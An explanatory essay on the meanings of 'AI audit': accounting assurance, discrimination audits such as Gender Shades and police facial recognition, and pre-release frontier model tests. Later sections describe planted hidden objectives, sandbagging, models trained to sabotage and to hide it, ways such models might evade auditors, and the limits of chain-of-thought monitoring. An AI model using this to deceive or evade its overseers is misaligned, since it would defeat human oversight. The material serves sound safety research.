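# What "AI audit" means to algorithmic-accountability and frontier-safety groups

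## What an audit is and where the two uses came from

An AI audit is an examination of an AI system, or of an organisation that builds or uses one, by people independent of the builders. Two groups in particular ask for such audits. Researchers, civil-rights groups and journalists in the algorithmic-accountability community study harm from automated systems already in use and want outsiders to check those systems for discrimination. The frontier-safety community includes researchers, evaluators and policy groups who worry about severe risks from the most capable general-purpose models. They want outsiders to check those models for danger and, more recently, to check the companies that build them.

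Suppose an employer uses software to score job applicants. An auditor calculates the share of each group that the software passed, then divides each share by the highest group's share. If the software passed 50 of every 100 men and 40 of every 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.8. New York City requires roughly this kind of bias audit. Now suppose a developer has trained a language model but not yet released it. An outside team gets early access, connects the model to a simulated computer network, and records how often the model breaks in without human help. This test does not compare results across protected groups.

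People call both of these "AI audits". In the talk *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Bogen (2025), the founder of a civil-society governance lab, warned an AI safety audience that the shared name leads to misunderstanding. In Bogen's account, everyone agrees that auditing is important, but at the end of the process one side, which had classifiers in mind, discovers that the other "only meant frontier models".

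### The accounting profession's definition

Accountants have the most exact vocabulary for this work, and their general term for it is "assurance engagement". *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* is the international standard for assurance work other than audits and reviews of past financial information. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' national edition (2022) defines an assurance engagement as one in which a practitioner gathers enough suitable evidence to express a conclusion. That conclusion must make intended users, other than the party responsible for the thing examined, more confident in the result of measuring that thing against criteria.

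The IAASB, the international board that writes the standard, breaks the definition into five elements in a companion framework that also covers financial audits:

1. Three separate parties take part. The practitioner does the work, the responsible party answers for the thing examined, and the intended users rely on the report. The responsible party may be one of the users but not the only one.
2. There is an appropriate subject matter, meaning something identifiable that people can measure consistently. It need not be money. Greenhouse gas emissions, the capacity of a facility, an IT system and a company's conduct all qualify.
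3. There are suitable criteria, the benchmarks for the judgement. They must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and the intended users must have access to them.
4. The practitioner obtains sufficient appropriate evidence. "Sufficient" refers to quantity and "appropriate" to quality, and a larger pile of poor evidence may not make up for its poverty.
5. The practitioner gives a conclusion in a written report.

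Two of the three parties can belong to the same company. *The five elements*, a guide from ICAEW, the English and Welsh chartered accountants' institute, allows for a case in which management runs the operation under scrutiny and the company's board reads the report. The guide does require the responsible party to acknowledge its responsibility, so the organisation under examination always knows about an assurance engagement. The IAASB does not accept vague descriptions of expectations as criteria, because different practitioners in similar circumstances should arrive at reasonably consistent measurements.

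Assurance comes at two levels. In a reasonable assurance engagement, the practitioner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and then states a positive opinion, for instance that an employer's published selection rates are accurate in all material respects. In a limited assurance engagement, the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports only whether anything came to light that suggests the figures are materially wrong. This second kind of conclusion is much weaker, but a reader who sees only the word "audit" cannot tell which kind the practitioner gave. Even reasonable assurance does not guarantee that the conclusion is correct, and a conclusion about a process ordinarily covers only the period examined, not whether the process will keep working.

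The hacking test in the example is incomplete by this standard. "The model broke in on three attempts out of ten" is a measurement. To provide assurance, the test would also need a level to judge that result against and someone other than the developer to receive the report. The hiring audit comes closer because a ratio can be compared with a legal benchmark, but a table of ratios without a conclusion would also fall short. An accountant doing either job could bring in a machine-learning specialist but would keep sole responsibility for the conclusion. The IAASB (2026) has amended its rules on outside experts for engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

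The IAASB also tells practitioners not to use the words "assurance", "audit" or "review" inappropriately in reports on other kinds of work. No body polices the word "audit" this way for AI. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* found no settled understanding of what an algorithmic audit is, and warned that a weak audit can excuse the harm it is supposed to reduce.

### From housing tests to algorithm audits

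The algorithmic-accountability community took the word "audit" from social science, not accounting. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) traces it to the research unit of the US Department of Housing and Urban Development, where economists in the 1970s developed a field experiment to detect racial discrimination in housing. Social scientists call this method an audit study. In person, testers who match on every relevant trait except one, such as race, apply for the same flat or job. By post, researchers send employers equivalent CVs under names such as Emily and Lakisha and count the replies.

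The postal form supports a firmer causal claim because the researchers assign the names at random, so a gap in replies points to the name. Two human testers always differ in other ways too, and may unintentionally act as the researcher expects. Both forms require deceiving the landlord or employer, who must not know about the study and so cannot consent to it. Scholars have accepted this because they consider the evidence important enough to society, and *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* (2023) adds that courts have deemed the classic studies legal.

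*Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) stresses that audit studies grew out of a tradition of social justice and participatory action. Researchers often worked with the communities that suffered the discrimination, although scholars have argued that the method later drifted away from those aims. Audits in this tradition are mainly done for the people who suffer discrimination, rather than for investors or customers who want to know whether they can trust a company's statements.

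Researchers began applying the method to software around 2010. In an early example cited in Penn HCI's course slides, *AI Auditing*, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found in 2013 that Black-sounding names were 25% more likely than white-sounding ones to bring up a Google ad suggesting an arrest record. A year later Sandvig and colleagues proposed a general programme for such audits. They began with SABRE, a flight-booking system that American Airlines had built and rigged to favour its own flights in the rankings. In 1984 the US Civil Aeronautics Board responded with a rule that gave anyone the right to see the ranking criteria. Sandvig and colleagues asked how the public could examine algorithms whose owners face no such rule.

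Sandvig and colleagues set out five designs. In a code audit, researchers read the algorithm itself, but they may miss harms that appear only when the code meets particular data. In a noninvasive user audit, they survey users about what a platform showed them, but lose the random assignment that made the original method convincing. In a scraping audit, a program sends the platform repeated queries. In a sock puppet audit, programs pose as users. In a crowdsourced audit, paid or volunteer humans replace those programs. Sandvig and colleagues thought this the most promising design, partly because real people are less likely than scripts to violate the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. They admitted that some of these designs stretched the word "audit".

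The change in target mattered more than the choice of design. The housing studies estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general, whereas an algorithm audit examines a named company, often one with most of its market. Sandvig and colleagues therefore expected organised corporate opposition and compared the work to investigative reporting. An audit of this kind needs a working system to test, so it examines one already in use. Auditors usually work from outside and without the owner's approval, because the owner has good reason to refuse.

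### From GPT-4 to frontier AI auditing

Outside testing of frontier models has a shorter history and began at developers' invitation. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its system card, a document on the model's risks, reported that the Alignment Research Center had tested early versions. This non-profit, whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether the model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown without human help. It found the model ineffective at this, but the finding was preliminary because the testers did not have the final version and could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the task). In May 2023, *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, by Toby Shevlane and colleagues, proposed that developers in general should test whether a model has dangerous capabilities and whether it is inclined to use them for harm, and should base decisions about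 training, release and security on the results.

This arrangement has little in common with a study that uses fictitious CVs, because the developer chose the tester, decided how much to share, and consented to everything. The testers also could not wait for people to be harmed. A test of whether a model can carry out a serious cyberattack is most useful before the model's public release, whereas a study of who is turned down for jobs needs people who have already been applying. Bogen points out that early testing can miss harms that appear only once a system is in real-world use.

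By 2026 part of the frontier-safety community had come to think that model tests were too narrow. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most third-party assessments still rely on public information and public products. When developers give more access, it says, they usually do so under bespoke contracts and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The paper calls for auditors to examine the whole company, including its information security, safety decisions and internal use of models, because a model can cause harm without ever being sold. It uses financial auditing as one of its examples and proposes a scale of AI Assurance Levels for how much confidence an audit gives. The frontier-safety use of "audit", which began with a developer's invitation to test a model, has thus moved towards the accountants' sense of the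 word. This broader kind of audit is still mostly a proposal, since the paper says that the two highest levels are not yet feasible.

### Two definitions side by side

In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) define an audit as any independent assessment of an identified target against explicit expectations, with accountability as its stated or unstated aim. This broad definition suits the algorithmic-accountability tradition. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing more narrowly, as work in which a third party with deep and secure access to confidential information rigorously checks what frontier developers claim about safety and security, and also judges the developers' systems and practices by relevant standards. They use "frontier" to mean general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art.

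| | Birhane and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Any specific, named system, dataset or similar object | Frontier developers, their systems and practices |
| Standard | Articulated expectations, from loose principles to a numerical threshold | The company's own claims, and relevant standards |
| Independence | Separation from the team that built the system; an in-house team can qualify | A third party |
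| Access | No minimum | Deep access to non-public information |
| Aim | Accountability | Justified confidence for outsiders |

The broad definition excludes more than its wording suggests. Birhane and colleagues left out studies of fairness or safety in the abstract, with no concrete target and no link to accountability, and still found 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 in the computing venues they searched. Most frontier AI audits would meet their definition, but some audits that meet it would not count as frontier AI audits. A sock puppet study of a video platform doesn't count because the researchers see no confidential information, and the hiring audit doesn't count because an employer that only uses a scoring tool is not a frontier developer. Brundage and colleagues leave such companies out on purpose because they think safety improvements by frontier developers benefit every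 product built on their models, and they say that assessments of deployed systems are still needed too.

Birhane and colleagues' definition can count the pre-release hacking test as a complete audit, provided that the testers are separate from the builders, name the model, state what they expect of it, and intend the result to inform a judgement with consequences. Brundage and colleagues treat the test as one part of an audit, because testing a model in isolation cannot settle whether the company's safety claims are true. The accountants' definition would exclude the covert study of a platform, because the platform's owner never acknowledged any responsibility. It would also exclude a frontier audit if the only available standard were too vague to apply consistently.

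### Neighbouring terms

Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that operates it. Verification is narrower and checks whether a specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. Red-teaming means deliberately probing a system to bring out its failures, though Bogen notes that some people use the term for a broad search for unforeseen risks and others for an investigation of one line of attack. An impact assessment sets out the effects a system may have on people. The German Marshall Fund observes that organisations often carry out algorithmic impact assessments on themselves. Certification is a formal declaration that something meets a set standard, and it may be based on an audit.

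Because these activities overlap in practice, Bogen's team sorted hundreds of assessment efforts by scope and independence instead of by label. Scope ranges from open exploration to a single metric. New York's hiring audit is highly specific and fairly independent, so it allows comparison between employers, but it is badly suited to finding a form of discrimination that nobody thought to measure. A developer's in-house red-teaming before release is broad and barely independent, and it can find a problem while there is still time to fix it.

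### Where the two uses can part

Comparing the two communities requires finer questions than the German Marshall Fund's, which ask who conducts an audit, what they examine, why and how. "Who" alone covers the auditor's independence, competence and access, and more of one can mean less of another. An outside researcher may be entirely independent because they have no contract, and unable to see the data for the same reason.

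It helps to ask seven questions about any proposed audit. Does it examine a model, a system in use, or a company? Which standard does the auditor apply, and who wrote it? Does the audit happen before release, after release, or continuously? How much can the auditor see? Who chooses and pays the auditor, and who can stop publication? What expertise does the auditor need, such as discrimination law, statistics, computer security, or the inner workings of neural networks? Does the report benefit the people a system has judged, the public, a regulator, or the company's customers and investors?

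## Auditing a deployed system for discrimination

Algorithmic-accountability groups ask for deployment audits, which examine a system in the setting where it is used. Birhane and colleagues divide an audit into four stages. Auditors first decide what harm to look for, sometimes using reports from people who have suffered it. They then state the standard they will judge the system against, take measurements, and bring the results to someone who can act on them. Not every audit includes all four stages, and a thorough one also checks later whether anyone fixed the system.

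### The decision, the groups and the data

To measure discrimination, an auditor needs a more specific question than "Is this hiring software fair?" The software may rank the applicants, a recruiter may cut the ranking to a shortlist, and a manager may make the offers. A gap between groups can appear at any of these stages and disappear at a later one, so the auditor either picks one decision or follows applicants through all of them. The auditor must also choose how finely to divide people. Women overall may do well while older women do badly, but figures for smaller groups are less reliable.

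The system owner's record of applicants and their outcomes is usually the best evidence, because it covers real people and reflects how staff used the software's output. An auditor who cannot get that record may still be able to query the system. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) proposes sock puppet audits, in which programs pose as users, to check whether social media platforms aim profile-based advertising at children.

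Solarova and colleagues made this proposal after reading some of the first audit reports that large platforms had to commission under the EU's Digital Services Act. The auditors had followed ISAE 3000, the accountants' standard. Its techniques include inspecting documents, interviewing managers and watching procedures. These can confirm that a safeguard exists on the day of the visit, but a recommender system responds differently to each user, and the company's description of it may be wrong. In one study that Solarova and colleagues cite, TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as its reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything.

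Querying a system with invented users can show how the software treats different inputs, but not how many real people it has turned away or what staff did with its results.

### The impact ratio

When a system allocates something people want, such as an interview, and nobody knows for certain who deserved it, auditors compare selection rates. The 0.8 in the earlier hiring example was an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose 400 people in group A apply and the employer selects 120 of them, or 30%, while 200 people in group B apply and the employer selects 40, or 20%. Group B's impact ratio is 0.20 / 0.30 = 0.67.

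Group B's applicants were therefore selected at two-thirds of group A's rate. The employer would have had to select 60 of them to match group A's rate, and 48 to reach a ratio of 0.80, the benchmark in the 1978 US federal guidelines on employee selection. If both groups had the same prospects, a gap this large would occur in only about one in a hundred such rounds, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With a tenth as many applicants (12 selected out of 40, against 4 out of 20), the ratio would still be 0.67, but chance would often produce it. The ratio is therefore hard to interpret without the group sizes and a significance test.

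The ratio also does not reveal the cause of a gap. Suppose the 600 applicants wanted two different kinds of work:

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse jobs | 112 of 320 (35%) | 28 of 80 (35%) | 1.00 |
| Office jobs | 8 of 80 (10%) | 12 of 120 (10%) | 1.00 |
| All jobs | 120 of 400 (30%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 0.67 |

For each kind of job, the employer selected the two groups at the same rate. The overall ratio is low because most of group B applied for the office jobs, which were harder to get. The employer might still have a case to answer if, for instance, its advertising steered group B towards those jobs, but the auditor would then be investigating the advertising rather than the selection software.

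An overall figure can also hide a gap. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) found no significant difference between men and women in overall hiring through Barcelona's public employment agency, but a ratio of 0.76 in shortlisting for full-time jobs.

The choice of outcome also affects how large the gap appears. The employer in the example rejected 70% of group A and 80% of group B. The ratio of those rejection rates is 0.875, which seems much milder than the 0.67 ratio of acceptance rates, although both describe the same decisions. An auditor cannot tell from any of these figures whether the successful applicants were the better ones, or whether the software or the recruiter produced the gap.

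### Error rates in Gender Shades

Auditors who know the right answers can count a system's mistakes. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) did this for three commercial programs, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company behind Face++, that guess from a photograph whether a face is male or female. Existing collections of test photographs were of little use for comparing groups, since in one of them 86.2% of the people had lighter skin. Buolamwini and Gebru built a new collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries partly because their parliaments had many women. A dermatologist supplied the final skin-type labels on a six-point scale, and the researchers counted the three lightest types as "lighter" and the other three as "darker".

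They ran the test in April and May 2017. The programs misclassified these shares of each group:

| | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

A company that published only the first column could have presented its product as ready for everyone. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the collection but accounted for more than 60% of each program's errors. Separate figures for women and for darker-skinned people would have shown part of the problem, but they would have been misleading for Face++, which did very well on darker-skinned men.

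The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which might have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the comparison on the South African members alone, whose portraits had consistent lighting and poses and included many people from both skin-type groups. The pattern held, and every mistake Microsoft's program made there was on a darker-skinned woman. The researchers could not tell whether skin tone itself caused the errors, because it may have correlated with face shapes or styles of presentation that were rare in the companies' training photographs.

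Gender Shades is only partly a deployment audit because it tested commercial programs on portraits, not in any particular use, and no one's job or liberty depended on the results. Guessing gender is also a different task from identifying a person. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested software that checks whether two photographs show the same person, and found that false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the program.

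### What the police did with a match

Testing police facial recognition software on a collection of portraits does not show whose faces the police search for, what officers do after a match, or how someone wrongly stopped can complain. Researchers call an audit that covers these questions "sociotechnical" because it examines how people and the technology work together. In *A Sociotechnical Audit*, Radiya-Dixit and Neff (2023) audited three police trials in England and Wales this way, and all three failed the audit.

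Radiya-Dixit (2022) had already published the detailed results in a longer report, also called *A Sociotechnical Audit*. In the first trial, from 2017 to 2019, South Wales Police used live cameras to compare passers-by with a watchlist. London's Metropolitan Police did the same in the second trial, from 2016 to 2019. In the third, from December 2021 to March 2022, South Wales officers used a phone app to identify people they had photographed.

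The audit consists of 41 yes-or-no questions. Only five concern the software's technical reliability, and the rest cover the law, human decision-making and outside oversight. For example, the auditor asks whether the force has clear limits on who can go on a watchlist, whether it publishes a demographic breakdown of the resulting arrests, and whether people who suffer harm have a route to redress beyond the usual complaints procedure. The auditor also checks whether an ethics committee can veto the project. South Wales Police had an ethics committee, but the force's own members made up 63% of those attending its meetings.

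The scores total 3 out of 41 for the first South Wales trial, 1 for the Metropolitan Police and 7 for the phone app. But Radiya-Dixit relied on public information and scored every unknown answer as a "no", so a force that took a precaution without disclosing it got no credit. Translating documents also counts as much as showing that the cameras were necessary. The South Wales trial's low score was unsurprising, because the Court of Appeal had already ruled the trial unlawful in 2020 and Radiya-Dixit based some of the questions on that ruling.

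Police forces often quote the false positive rate, the share of all people scanned whom the software wrongly matched. Radiya-Dixit imagines cameras that scan 10,000 people and produce ten matches, seven of them wrong. The false positive rate is only 0.07%, but the precision, the share of matches that are right, is 30%. In the trials with live cameras, precision was 24% in South Wales and 19% in London.

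Officers reviewed the software's matches before acting on them, and police forces present this "human in the loop" as a safeguard. Of the matches that officers accepted and could then check with the person concerned, 69% were correct in South Wales and 36% in London.

Staff also control settings that can change which people the errors affect most. The software reports a match when the similarity between two faces passes a threshold, which the Metropolitan Police set at 0.55 in its trials. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at Cambridge, which published Radiya-Dixit's report, compared this setting with later tests by the National Physical Laboratory and concluded that the software would have performed worse for Black people than for white people.

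The phone app is the best example of why to look beyond the software, because its software seems to have worked. Every time police used the app, the match came up as the top result. South Wales Police had tested it beforehand and found no evidence of bias, although the force did not publish the demographic make-up of its test data. But the watchlist contained all the force's custody images, whatever the offence, including images of people who were arrested but never convicted. Radiya-Dixit reports that keeping these people's images is unlawful.

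### Publication and repair

Once auditors have found a problem, they must decide whom to tell first. Buolamwini and Gebru sent their paper to the three companies on 19 December 2017, without the companies' names in it, and published it with the names in February 2018. Security researchers disclose software flaws in much the same way, so that a company has time to respond but knows that the findings will be published.

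For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the Gender Shades test in August 2018 and added products from Amazon and Kairos. Microsoft, IBM and Face++, the three companies tested originally, had all released new versions. The gap between the groups with the highest and lowest error rates had shrunk from about 21 percentage points to 1.5 at Microsoft, from about 34 to 3.6 at Face++, and from about 34 to 16.7 at IBM. Overall accuracy had also improved, so the companies had not narrowed the gap by making the programs worse for everyone else. The two added products did much worse, with Amazon's misclassifying 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's 22.5%.

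The comparison suggests, but doesn't prove, that public naming pushed the three companies to act. Raji and Buolamwini had no earlier figures for Amazon and Kairos, so they could not tell how fast those two had been improving. Gender Shades also gave enough detail for anyone to rebuild the collection, so the three companies may have tuned their programs to this kind of portrait.

A company's own account of its repairs needs checking too. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its replica of the test, whereas Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only the guesses that its software scored above 99% for confidence.

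### A good score for a bad system

Some critics in the algorithmic-accountability community object that a system can pass a fairness test even if it should not exist. Cameras that identified everyone at a demonstration with equal accuracy would pass any comparison between groups, but might still frighten people away from protesting. South Wales Police used live facial recognition at a peaceful anti-arms protest. If the use itself is wrong, making the software more accurate can make matters worse, because it becomes better at surveillance. Collecting the data to improve it can also cause harm. IBM responded to Gender Shades by building a more diverse facial recognition dataset from images on the photo-sharing site Flickr, whose users had not agreed to this use.

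Radiya-Dixit shares this worry and treats a poor audit score as evidence against a deployment, but says a good score does not "green-light" it or justify lifting a ban. Auditors cannot enforce that rule, and Radiya-Dixit concedes that people could use published results to justify adopting the technology.

Defenders of auditing can point to good evidence that audits have led companies to repair products, and to weaker evidence that audits have led companies to withdraw them. In June 2020 IBM left the facial recognition market, Amazon suspended police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft repeated that it would not let police use its own until the United States had a federal law governing the technology. Gender Shades probably contributed to these decisions, since Amazon shareholders had cited it in a letter asking the company to stop selling to police. But the announcements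 came more than two years after the study and during mass protests for racial equity, which were surely a more immediate cause. Birhane and colleagues find that only some audits lead to consequences like these.

The reply also covers only systems that fail, so it doesn't answer the objection, which is about systems that pass. The phone app would have passed a test of accuracy alone. Radiya-Dixit's audit guards against this by starting with the law, before the software's performance. One early question is whether the police have proved that facial recognition is strictly necessary compared with less intrusive methods, and in all three trials the answer was no.

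## Pre-release model tests and the definition of an audit

When frontier-safety groups say that someone audited a model before release, they often mean a dangerous-capability evaluation or an alignment audit. The first tests whether the model can do something that would enable severe harm. The second looks for goals or tendencies that the developer did not intend. Both can be done before a police force, an employer or anyone else uses the model.

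### A capability test from threat model to report

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tracked the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes AISI's test of the model, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026.

Testers begin with a threat model, an account of who might cause harm and how. In AISI's test, the imagined attacker wants to take over a company's entire network by directing an AI model that already has access to it.

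Testers can't let a model attack a real company, so they build proxy tasks. Some of AISI's tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. But each challenge tests a single skill, and a real attack involves dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network, or "cyber range". The attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete it.

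The simulated network is easier to attack than many real ones. It has no active defenders and lacks security tools that companies often use, and the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. For these reasons, AISI says it can't be sure whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

Testers then try to draw out the model's best performance, a step called elicitation. A poor score may mean that the model lacks the skill, that the testers gave it too little time or the wrong tools, or that it underperformed on purpose ("sandbagging"). AISI let the model use up to 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write) on each attempt. Performance was still rising at that limit, and AISI expects a larger budget would have raised it further, so the scores probably understate what the model can do.

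Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. No earlier model had completed it, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. One success is enough to show that the model can complete the attack, but ten attempts are too few to estimate its success rate precisely. Three successes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

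A failed test shows much less about a model's abilities than a successful one. Mythos Preview did not complete AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial control equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary computer network around that equipment, so AISI could not judge its skill with the equipment itself. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model), which completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10, up from 3. The improvement on The Last Ones could easily be luck, but no model had completed Cooling Tower before. The first failure therefore did not establish a limit for every version called "Mythos Preview".

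The next step is to compare the score with a threshold. Developers' own policies set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous capability that call for stronger safeguards. In its published account, AISI compared Mythos Preview with other models and with human working time, but did not apply a threshold. Readers therefore learn that the model is better at hacking than its predecessors, but not whether it is too capable at hacking to be released.

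The last step is the report, in which AISI concluded that the model can by itself attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it has access to them. AISI then advised organisations that might be attacked to install security updates, control access and keep thorough logs. This advice included no action for Anthropic to take.

### Looking for hidden objectives

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when asked, while an alignment audit investigates what it tends to do unasked. There is no known list of a real model's faults to check an audit against, so an auditor who finds nothing can't tell whether the model is sound or the search was poor. Researchers therefore test auditors by planting a fault in a model and seeing whether people who don't know what it is can find it.

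*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind auditing exercise run by Anthropic researchers. They used invented documents to teach a language model that reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training, have odd preferences, for instance for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the language model to exploit some of these preferences, and it came to pursue whatever it had been taught graders would reward. Four teams investigated the finished model without knowing any of this. Three could examine its training data and its weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find it.

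The successful teams searched the training data, analysed the model's internal activity, and probed its behaviour. In one probe, an investigator has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which may reveal what it has learned to hide as an assistant.

The result suggests that auditors do better with deep access, but there were only four teams. The unsuccessful one lacked both the weights and the data, so the comparison can't show which mattered more. The exercise may also have been easy. The evaluation non-profit METR wrote in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that it was unsurprising that auditors, especially those with the training data, caught behaviour so broad, common and easy to trigger. METR was unsure whether Anthropic would catch rarer or more sophisticated faults.

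A larger experiment complicates the lesson about access. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model with various tools, then made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of investigations with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with its best tool, in which a second AI model wrote many varied passages for the target to continue. None of the tools for inspecting the model's internals did as well overall, and one of them cut the success rate to 22.3%.

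Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With the best tool, the agent succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents describing the behaviour. It did far worse on models trained on example conversations. Nobody knows whether a model that went wrong by accident would be more like the first kind or the second. The agent also knew in every case that there was something to find.

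Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, removed that last advantage by mixing three models they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, with two that had no such training. An automated agent first produced about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher who helps carry out Anthropic's real alignment audits then had two hours to identify the saboteurs, and classified all five models correctly. The researcher was more than 97% confident about each saboteur, and gave each of the other two models a less than 50% chance of being one.

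The agent would have missed two of the three saboteurs without the researcher. It had recorded clear examples of their sabotage in individual conversations, but lost them when it averaged and summarised thousands of results. The test was also fairly easy because the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide. Treutlein and colleagues say that a model whose sabotage looked like honest mistakes would be much harder to catch, and that a model able to recognise a test might behave well until the test was over.

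Anthropic's own staff carry out these alignment audits before a release. "Audit" here refers to a method of investigation and does not imply that anyone outside the company checked the result.

### METR's review of a sabotage risk report

An outside reviewer can check what a company concludes from such work. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk that Anthropic's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe through their own misaligned actions. It based this conclusion on claims that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. It then considered nine routes to catastrophe, such as planting weaknesses in code or corrupting the training data of future models.

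METR examined this argument instead of running a new test. It began its official review on 20 August 2025 and published the result on 28 October. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of the report, a draft of an internal review, samples of data from earlier alignment assessments, and the evidence behind an earlier decision about the model's capabilities. METR also reviewed Anthropic's reasons for cutting passages from the public version and, on balance, thought they were good.

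METR had Anthropic complete what it calls an assurance checklist of assumptions on which the review would depend. One was that nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform in tests during training. Others concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Developers read this text for signs of bad intentions, but a model that is penalized in training for writing such things may learn to leave them out. Anthropic first answered that it had put negligible training pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Testers who only queried the finished model would have struggled to discover this, because it concerns how the company trained the model.

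METR agreed that the risk was low, but thought Opus 4 could in theory be doing significant "instinctual" misaligned reasoning without writing it down, and that Anthropic's tests might not reveal this. It considered this unlikely, partly because the model's abilities were limited. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. Anthropic then dealt with many of METR's objections, and the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant issues.

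The review had clear weaknesses. METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers, but had completed only one interview by the time of publication. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much Anthropic had increased the effective computing power behind its models. Anthropic read the review before publication to check for confidential information, but changed nothing. In a statement that a commenter reposted on a forum, METR said it had to assume good faith on many points and that its practices would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

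METR has since repeated the exercise. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. For this review, it received five passages missing from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of another Anthropic risk report that deals with automated research. METR wrote two reviews each time because Anthropic was revising its report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered several companies, none of which had the right to approve it before publication. However, METR says it did not design this pilot to provide robust accountability.

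### Four cases against the accountants' definition

Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review among the first audits to reach the lowest level of their assurance scale. The review also fits the accountants' older definition if it has the five elements of an assurance engagement. The table compares the review with AISI's first test of Mythos Preview, a New York bias audit, and Gender Shades, a study of commercial face-analysis software done without the companies' invitation.

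| | Cyber-range test | Sabotage risk review | New York bias audit | Gender Shades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three parties | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Subject matter | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Criteria | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Evidence | Enough for a narrow claim | Partly | Depends on the records | Enough for a narrow claim |
| Written conclusion | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |

METR's review separates the three parties most clearly. Anthropic made the claims and answered for them, METR examined them, and outsiders could read the result. In New York, the employer answers for its use of the hiring software, an independent auditor does the calculation, and job applicants can read the published summary. AISI's test has a tester, a developer and readers, but in its account AISI doesn't mention any statement by Anthropic accepting responsibility for what was tested. The companies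 in Gender Shades had accepted no such responsibility.

**Subject matter.** Different testers could count completed attack steps, selected applicants or misclassified faces in much the same way if they specified the software version. The chance that a model will contribute to a catastrophe is harder to measure. Two careful reviewers could agree on every fact in Anthropic's report and still estimate that chance differently. They could more easily agree on whether the evidence supports a particular claim, so the review partly qualifies.

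None of the four cases had a threshold, fixed in advance, for an acceptable result. AISI counted steps but did not say how many would be too many. METR rated each of Anthropic's claims for the rigour of the analysis and the adequacy of the information, and it published what each rating meant. But it defined a "critical" issue as one serious enough to make METR disagree with the main conclusion, so the rating depended on its own judgement. Neither METR nor Anthropic defined "very low". New York prescribes how to calculate the impact ratio but sets no pass mark. Gender Shades compared error rates between groups and left readers to decide how large a gap was acceptable.

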